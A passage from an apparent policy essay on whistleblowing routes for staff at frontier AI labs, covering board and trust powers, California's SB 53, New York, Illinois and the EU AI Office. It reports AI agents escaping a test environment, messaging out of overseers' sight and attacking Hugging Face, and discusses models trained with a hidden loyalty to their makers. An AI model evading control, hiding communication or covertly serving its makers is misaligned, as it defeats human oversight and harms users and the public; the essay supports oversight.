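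A controlled board keeps its powers until the controller acts. In the break-in case, the directors could preserve the logs, suspend access and tell a prosecutor what they had found, and new directors could not undo that disclosure. This would take unusual nerve, because directors at such companies owe their seats to the person they would be confronting. In *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, Atkins and Lockwood (2019) highlight the part of that case in which the court considered whether personal ties had compromised a director.

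The private-use case looks worst when the company has a controlling shareholder. Delaware law shields many dealings between a company and its controller from lawsuits if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves them in good faith, knowing the material facts. The board decides which directors count as disinterested. A controller who wanted a model for personal political work might therefore get a friendly committee's approval in advance, although a court could still ask whether the committee had acted in good faith.

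Neither Altman nor Dario Amodei has this kind of voting control. A nonprofit has a large say in who becomes a director at OpenAI, as does a trust at Anthropic.

### How directors find out what happened

Most outside directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year and learn about the company from the people they are supposed to oversee. Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had found out about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. When a lawyer asked Sutskever how well Toner and McCauley knew OpenAI's operations, he said they "seemed to have some familiarity" but that he found it hard to assess.

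Directors with more technical expertise would help, though perhaps less than expected, because the board lacked investigative skill more than scientific skill. Sutskever was one of the world's most accomplished AI researchers and worked inside the company every day, yet he passed along claims he had not checked. He later said that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

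The break-in case would require both skills. The head of security is the obvious person to ask whether a logged attack was an authorised test, but may report to the chief executive. A special committee could instead hire an independent evaluator to read the logs. This evaluator would work for people who can order staff to hand over more records, unlike one whom management has invited in. The hidden-loyalty case would still be difficult, because an expert who examines a model and finds nothing may have missed a hidden loyalty.

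An employee can make the directors' task much easier by being precise. A useful letter would say which system holds the logs, who apart from the chief executive's close colleagues can read them, and what paperwork an authorised test would have left. The committee could then ask for the test's written approval before interviewing the chief executive.

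## What can a nonprofit parent or a trust do?

At most companies, only the shareholders can replace the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic each have another body above the board, partly so that investors alone do not decide what happens to powerful AI. OpenAI's is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is a small group of trustees. If the directors don't act on an employee's warning, the employee could take it to the body above them.

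### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through the size of its stake. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, these shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The foundation cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can replace directors until a majority is willing to do so.

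The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can intervene more directly by requiring safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On those questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

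It is less clear whether the committee could halt a model's training or internal use. Its remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so a training run might need its approval. But "up to and including" could mean that halting a release is the strongest measure it can take. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". A chief executive could therefore argue that the committee has no say over a model that never leaves the company, as in the break-in and private-use cases.

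The committee has delayed releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Musk's suit against OpenAI in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had earlier quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen as calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that criticism, but delays that no executive resisted are little evidence of what would happen if the chief executive were the accused.

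### Nearly the same people on both boards

When Not For Private Gain checked in early September 2026, every director of the OpenAI company also sat on the OpenAI foundation's board. Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on both boards. Altman therefore helps govern the charity that is supposed to oversee him. The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second foundation-only director. By early September it had not named one, and the two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

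This overlap makes the removal power much less useful. Directors who would not confront the chief executive as company directors are unlikely to remove themselves when they meet as foundation directors. A defender could answer that their legal duties differ in the two roles, since the foundation's directors owe loyalty to the mission and the public. The California agreement requires annual training on the difference, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

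Kolter has more distance from the company. He can attend all meetings of its board and board committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, along with any additional information they are given about safety and security. However, if an executive hides something from the directors, Kolter won't see it either.

The foundation can also get at the facts by asking for the company's research, models and employees, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. In principle, the committee could have engineers test a suspect model. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee consists of part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization"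 and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that the committee would hear of misuse in time. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, although its agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board since May. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. Executives had no obvious reason to hide those failures, but leaders who were misusing a model would have a reason to hide it.

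An employee's letter could get around that, but OpenAI's published policy does not appear to give staff a way to contact the committee directly. It lets the Compliance team decide whether to pass on a safety concern. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the three fired safety researchers addressed a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in October 2026, after they had lost their jobs. Nothing prevents a current employee from writing to Kolter, but SB 53's protection would be even less certain than for a letter to one of the company's own directors, because Kolter does not sit on the company's board.

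### The attorneys general as charity supervisors

A charity has no owners who could sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Both attorneys general can investigate a charity and ask a court to enforce its directors' duties.

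Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, had considerable influence over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after they applied pressure. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) noted that they could complicate or perhaps stop the plan, so OpenAI had a strong reason to satisfy them. But Jennings's review took just over a year and required outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

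The California agreement requires the foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, such as the loss of the sole right to appoint directors;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Delaware's agreement has a similar notice period for the first three. The foundation must also warn California's attorney general before any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority. Foundation directors are available to the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The office can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the transactions that need notice. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

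Under these terms, the attorney general would learn if leaders openly tried to take away the foundation's powers, but no one is required to report that leaders are misusing a model. An official could ask about misuse at a quarterly meeting, but would first need some reason to suspect it, which an employee could provide.

Charity supervision might matter most in the private-use case, where a prosecutor would find no crime. The foundation's directors must support its mission of benefiting humanity, and it is hard to see how reserving a model for the leaders' political advantage does that. An attorney general could ask a court whether directors who approved the arrangement had breached their duty. The argument is untested, and OpenAI would probably answer that the model belongs to the company, not the charity.

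Neither office is known to have gone to court under the 2025 agreements. The Not For Private Gain review, which runs to early September 2026, records no enforcement by either office and no known event that required the 21 days' notice. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued both OpenAI's foundation and the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices over the safeguards OpenAI used when it tested its models. His office did not announce a claim for breach of the 2025 agreement.

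The lawsuit suggests that Bonta is fairly independent of OpenAI, even though the company brings California a lot of investment. It also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get facts. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has yet tested the allegations. If they are true, an employee who can tell investigators which records exist would be very useful. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invites anyone with information about such incidents to contact the office.

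### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a nonprofit parent. The trustees hold a single share, known as Class T, that lets them choose some of the company's directors. The share pays them nothing, and they cannot sell it.

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing provides for five trustees, and there were four after Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Quartz (2026) also names Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global-health leader who chairs the trust, and Richard Fontaine, a national-security expert. The fourth is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background in law, governance and international affairs Shah praised in Anthropic's announcement of the appointment. According to Quartz, none of the trustees owns a stake in Anthropic, and neither management nor investors select them. They are therefore better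 placed to judge a chief executive than most directors of OpenAI's foundation. But none of the four has had a career in AI research, so they would need help assessing a technical allegation.

The usual account, as in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), is that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three outright and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If this is right, the trust can replace only three directors on its own, one short of a majority.

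The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It also seems to have limited rights to information. Trustees advise the board and leadership, reportedly receive regular safety briefings, and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. Published accounts mention no right to demand usage logs, question staff or examine a model, and no channel for staff to reach the trustees.

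### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing left the trust's share in place, but it also gave a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders one share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. To control it, Dario Amodei would need the support of three other co-founders, all of whom he has worked with for years.

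The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic created that power to keep the board independent, but controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee, where she helps choose directors. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, so the listing also gives employees the complaints channel that Sarbanes-Oxley requires.

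Stockholders can change the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's legal designers, describes a process that requires a supermajority of stockholders, with the required share rising over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) says that before November 2025, one of two possible routes required 75% of certain votes. Press accounts of the prospectus do not give the current threshold. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards it, outside investors cannot abolish the trust without them. The founders, who might be the people an employee is accusing, would then need to win over only some of the other stockholders.

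### A warning about a hidden loyalty

If an engineer at OpenAI found training data that rewarded a model for favouring the chief executive's interests when it advised officials, and wrote to Kolter, the committee could delay the model's release while someone examined it. This power is unusually well suited to a hidden loyalty, because much of the harm would come after release and the committee would not have to prove a crime first.

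The committee would still have to find the loyalty. If it asked OpenAI's own engineers, the leaders would probably hear about it, so it would do better to bring in an independent evaluator. Kolter would also need the support of colleagues who sit on the company's board with Altman. A halt on release might not stop the leaders from using the model internally to help train its successor, and the successor could inherit the loyalty.

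An engineer at Anthropic could write to Shah, but a trustee cannot halt a release. The trustees could pass the warning to the directors they elected, who could then press the full board to act. If those directors believed the chief executive instead, the trustees would have to find replacements who understood AI well enough to disagree with him. That would probably take weeks, by which time the model might already be on sale. Even then, the other four directors could outvote the three new ones.

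TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients worried by OpenAI's November 2023 crisis that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. An employee with an urgent warning might find this less reassuring, because a structure that prevents the rash dismissal of a leader may also delay a justified one. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor cited by HeadTopics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

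Defenders of Anthropic's trust can argue that its power to appoint directors has most of its effect before any crisis. A director who owes the seat to the trustees has less reason to defer to the chief executive, and may act on a warning without the trustees having to replace anyone. This is plausible, but there is no publicly known case in which a director chosen by the trust has had to act against the chief executive.

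## What can California and other states do with a report?

California's attorney general can act on an employee's report about any AI company, whether or not a charity controls it. State law protects most employees who report a crime or a false safety statement to the attorney general, who can then issue subpoenas and sue. But neither the attorney general nor the state's emergency office has clear power to halt a model without a court order.

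### Who has protection, and whom they can tell

Under SB 53, a company that passes the act's computing threshold but not its $500 million revenue threshold is a frontier developer. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish covered employees for reporting such a risk. A company that passes both thresholds is a large frontier developer, which must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

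It is hard to say which companies are in each tier. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could confirm only OpenAI as large, and it put xAI in the lower tier. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the same month, also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies under Californian and European rules. xAI has probably moved up a tier since then, because SpaceX now owns it and affiliates' revenue counts. For the other big companies, the uncertainty is about computing power, and an engineer who worked on the training run may know the figure when no outsider does.

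The definition of a covered employee is vaguer, because it depends on who is responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft causes loss. The Institute for Law & AI therefore thinks a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. The engineer who removed the model's safeguards in the break-in case may or may not be covered. The law probably doesn't cover contractors at all, even though companies often hire them to test models.

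For most reports this uncertainty doesn't matter, because section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee in California who tells a government agency about a breach of state or federal law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe there was a breach, but doesn't have to be right. Covered employees need SB 53's protection only when they want to report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk and nobody has broken a law.

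SB 53 protects these reports if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and neither law expressly protects someone who goes to a newspaper. An employee can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, but the office must refer calls to the appropriate agency. If the model broke into a state regulator's systems, the chief executive could read a report referred to that regulator, so the employee should name the victim at the start of the call.

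An employee who suffers retaliation after making a protected report has a fairly good case. Under SB 53, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can restrain the company while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a negligible amount for a frontier AI company.

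### Does a cyberattack ordered by a human count?

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, is only part of its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable, the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must contribute materially to the harm, and the harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

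- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

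The Institute for Law & AI concludes that if a human directs a model to commit a cyberattack, a murder or a theft, the risk falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however large the harm. This is the natural reading of the second item. Oddly, it means that the risk of AI agents shutting down a power grid counts as catastrophic if they would act on their own initiative, but may not if they would act on a chief executive's orders.

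The text is more open to argument than the institute allows. It refers to oversight, intervention and supervision, but doesn't mention direction. An executive who approves each step of an intrusion is clearly supervising it. But an executive who types one instruction and leaves the model to choose its own methods and targets for two days has directed the attack without obviously supervising it. The California Legislature also told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. No court is known to have interpreted the phrase, so an employee would be unwise to risk their job by relying on the broader reading.

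The dispute hardly matters in the break-in case, because the harm is too small on either reading. Copying a critic's mailbox will not injure 50 people and is very unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage. The institute's reading becomes important for much bigger attacks, such as leaders using a model to disable a rival's data centres.

### The four cases under California law

The break-in is still reportable as a crime, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it to the attorney general, whatever the employee's job and however small the damage. The company may also have breached SB 53, which requires a large developer's framework to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. If the company promised a review in its framework and the chief executive skipped it, the company has broken the act by not following its framework. This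 kind of breach is harder to establish against a company that promised little.

The concealment case fits SB 53 best, and any employee can report the false statement. The first item in the definition also covers help with a biological weapon, whether or not a human is directing the model, so a covered employee could report the danger before the leaders had published anything. The leaders' best defence would be that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so the most useful evidence is anything that shows they had read the test result.

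Leaders who say nothing may be safer than leaders who lie. Ganz and Koch complain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that until harm has occurred, companies don't have to report the specifics of a risk or update an assessment when they discover a new risk. This leaves employees with the burden of reporting the danger.

An employee can report the hidden loyalty as suspected fraud once the model is on sale, but during training a covered employee would probably have to show a catastrophic risk. Under the third item, the employee could argue that a model evades its user's control if it secretly serves its makers while a government department is using it. The employee would still need to connect the loyalty to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is plausible if the department runs a power grid and much less so if the model only slants its policy advice.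 Nobody is known to have tested this argument either.

In the private-use case, where the leaders break no clear law, the employee may have no protected report to make. The possible exception is again the company's published framework. If it promised that nobody would use a model internally without certain safeguards, and the leaders used one without them, that is a violation. An employee in this position should compare the framework with what the leaders are doing before deciding that the law offers no protection.

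### What the attorney general can order, and what needs a judge

The attorney general is the only person who can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and the possible violations are:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a false statement about catastrophic risk or about the framework;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
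- failing to comply with the framework.

Only large frontier developers face these penalties, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A company could be penalized for multiple violations, but the total would probably still be small compared with the value of a frontier model.

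SB 53 does not mention a power for the attorney general to stop a model's training or use, or to ask a court to do so. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees against retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI also says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. A covered employee could therefore be fully protected when reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, who would have no obvious legal basis for acting on the report.

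The attorney general has to use older, more general laws to get an order against a company, as Bonta has done in his case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that harms a whole community, such as a polluting factory. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. Because "unlawful" can refer to a breach of another statute, Bonta could use the Unfair Competition Law to bring SB 53 into the case. But there is no publicly known penalty under SB 53 itself.

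The penalties sought in this case are also modest. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the state may well count violations differently. The state also wants a court order to change how OpenAI operates, and wants the company to give up any profits from the practices at issue, which Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports. Those requests could affect OpenAI far more than the penalties. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem every major lab has identified.

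A similar suit would fit the break-in case reasonably well, because using a model to commit crimes is an unlawful practice if it is part of the business. The company might answer that the chief executive was acting on a private grudge and not as part of the business. A nuisance claim would be hard to support for an attack on one critic. In the private-use case, the attorney general would have to argue that the leaders' conduct was "unfair" even though it was lawful, and that customers or competitors had some stake in it. The attorney general could make that argument, but it is a weak basis for asking a judge to take a model away from its owner.

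The OpenAI case also suggests how quickly a state can act. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026, and Bonta sued on 16 November, nearly four months later. That is quick for a complicated state lawsuit, but no court had ruled when he filed. An insider might have shortened the investigation by identifying incidents missing from OpenAI's answers.

Bonta is elected, and no AI company can dismiss him. He has also investigated more than one of them. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions a separate inquiry, opened in January, into sexual images produced with xAI's Grok. But the state does face financial pressure. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and budget projections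 in which this money helps turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite this pressure, but a future attorney general might be more cautious, particularly if the accused threatened to move the company.

### The Office of Emergency Services

The other state recipient is the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under SB 53, it collects reports of critical safety incidents. A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The office also receives companies' confidential summaries of risk from internal use of their models.

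Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which "may" review their reports but "shall" review a company's. An employee who reports as a member of the public therefore has no assurance that anyone will read the report. If the chief executive is the one misusing the model, the company is unlikely to send a report that the office would have to review.

An employee also has less protection when reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. Because the office is a government agency, section 1102.5 covers a report to it about a breach of law, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a protected recipient for reports of dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI calls this separation "perhaps unusual", since companies must send their own incident reports to the office. The safer course is to send the warning to the attorney general and copy in the office only if there is a clear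 legal violation.

Most incidents reportable under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the company's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is not clear that the Hugging Face attack, the most notorious AI incident of 2026, met either description, so it may not have been reportable. OpenAI seems to have noticed this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would help with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it might miss the break-in case, where the chief executive is using a finished model that is not in training or evaluation.

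Ganz and Koch hoped that the office could force companies to do better by specifying the details of their risk assessments. The text of SB 53 doesn't clearly support this. The company chooses what its assessments contain, and can set its own reasonable schedule for sending summaries of them if it tells the office in writing. The office's express power to make regulations covers accepting equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's. It has no stated power to demand logs, enter a building or order a shutdown.

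Governor Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Research alone would not give the state legal authority to shut down a model, and a switch designed to stop agents that disobey the company might not stop agents that are obeying its chief executive.

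SB 53 allows the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. This could get a warning to someone with more power, but the employee cannot control who that is. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. However, the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not require either office to keep a reporter anonymous or the report otherwise confidential.

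### Would anyone there understand the report?

In 2025, Ganz and Koch wrote that AI expertise "barely exists" in California's government, although the attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. They cited a survey of staff at frontier labs by AIWI, a whistleblowing group, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The essay doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, it is a bad sign if the people best placed to report misuse doubt that the government would understand them.

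The attorney general's office has probably learned a lot since then. Its complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under Bonta and describes in some detail how agents escaped a test environment and the company failed to notice. But OpenAI and outside investigators had already published technical reports on that attack. An allegation of a hidden loyalty would come without such reports, so the office would have to hire or borrow experts. Neither office appears to have published how many technical specialists it employs.

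There are also no published counts of reports yet. From January 2027, the attorney general must report each year, in anonymised form, on covered employees' disclosures under SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The attorney general's report only has to include disclosures the office has reviewed, and it can leave out employees who relied only on section 1102.5. A count of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that staff were afraid to report, or that they reported in some other way.

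### New York and Illinois

An employee's protection depends largely on where they work. Someone who works for a California company from its New York office would normally rely on New York law, which is better for the employee in some ways. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York protects contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. The danger can be to a single person. The public bodies that can receive a report include Congress and other legislatures. The employee is generally expected to try telling a supervisor first, with exceptions that include imminent danger and a reasonable fear that the supervisor would destroy evidence.

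New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53 and gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise similar. Companies will report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline is more useful in an emergency, but the state still depends on the company to file the report. As in California, an official who wanted to halt a model would probably have to go to court.

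Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, but the state's general Whistleblower Act may matter more to an employee who wants to warn someone. It protects a good-faith report to a government agency about a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also names board members among the people inside a company who can receive a protected report, whereas SB 53 leaves it unclear whether writing to a single director is protected. Neither state's law clearly helps in the private-use case, where nobody's health or safety is in obvious danger.

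### What Congress could take away

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a company and a federal agency. So far, the main attempts to override state AI laws have come from the executive branch. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also sought comment in July 2026 on a statement that federal rules implicitly preempt conflicting state AI laws. Neither step removed SB 53. Congress could override it by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

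The bill with the best prospects began as a draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The version they released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. The draft also included whistleblower protection for contractors as well as employees, and penalties of up to $1 million a day. These provisions might have strengthened a report to California's attorney general, although the state would have lost control of the rules.

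Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Section 9(b) of the July version would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting, outside auditing or risk transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast. These areas cover most of what SB 53 requires of companies, although it is debatable whether duties California has already imposed count as new.

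The section would leave laws of general application in place, so section 1102.5, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law would probably survive, as would claims like those Bonta has brought against OpenAI. The concealment case would be at greater risk, because SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could fall within "risk transparency". If a federal ban replaced SB 53's, section 1102.5 would still protect an employee who reported the false statement to the attorney general, because it also covers violations of federal law.

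Trahan changed direction on 19 November, when she released an outline that would make the federal act a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. The full text was not yet public at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without him, now that Democrats are about to control both chambers. Even if her version passed, someone would have to decide which law was more protective. A federal act might protect contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, but make it harder for employees to qualify. It would then be stronger than California's law for some people and weaker for others.

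## What can the European Commission do with an insider's report?

Congress may override California's frontier law but not the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission enforces the act through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a company's documents, test its models, keep them off the European market and fine it far more than California can under SB 53. The Commission also accepts anonymous reports from insiders. But the act regulates products, and a company's leaders can misuse a model long before it goes on sale.

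### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it to report harmful practices or breaches of the AI Act. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, writes that these people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. A director who has failed to persuade the rest of the board could therefore use it.

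The reporter can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer the AI Office's questions through a secure inbox without giving a name. This makes the reporting tool more useful than a one-way tip line, because officials can ask for missing details. The answers may still reveal who the reporter is, as they can on a company's own hotline.

The Commission promises updates on a report's progress but gives no public deadline for a reply. It also does not appear to have published figures on the tool's use, so outsiders can't tell whether a report has ever led to an inquiry.

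An employee also needs to choose the right form. The AI Office runs a separate complaints tool, which requires the complainant's name and contact details. This tool does not take complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

The report should concern a breach of the AI Act, but hacking a critic is a crime under other laws. An employee reporting the break-in case should therefore also explain how the company failed to comply with the act, for instance by never assessing the risk of someone using the model this way.

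### Whom European law protects

Article 87 of the AI Act extends Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, to people who report breaches of the act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date this protection began. Anyone who used the Commission's whistleblower tool before then, in its first eight months, therefore took a greater risk.

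Each member state applies the directive through its own legislation. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, former staff and job applicants who learned of a breach through work. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another, justified reason.

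"Breach" here includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach. This broad definition helps an employee who sees leaders training a hidden loyalty into a model they have not yet sold to anyone.

An employee may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Governments are supposed to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the employee sees no risk of retaliation, but an employee who goes to the authorities first keeps full protection. The company or national authority must acknowledge a report within seven days. It then has three months to tell the employee what it has done or plans to do. A national authority can extend this to six months in justified cases.

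People who report to an EU body get protection on the same terms. The AI Office may not have to meet these deadlines, though, because the directive is addressed to member states.

This uncertainty matters if the employee later wants to go public. The directive protects a public disclosure if the employee first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time. An employee who told only the AI Office can't be sure when that time ran out. Reporting to a national authority as well would start a clearer clock. The employee can also go public immediately with reasonable grounds to believe that:

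- the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; or
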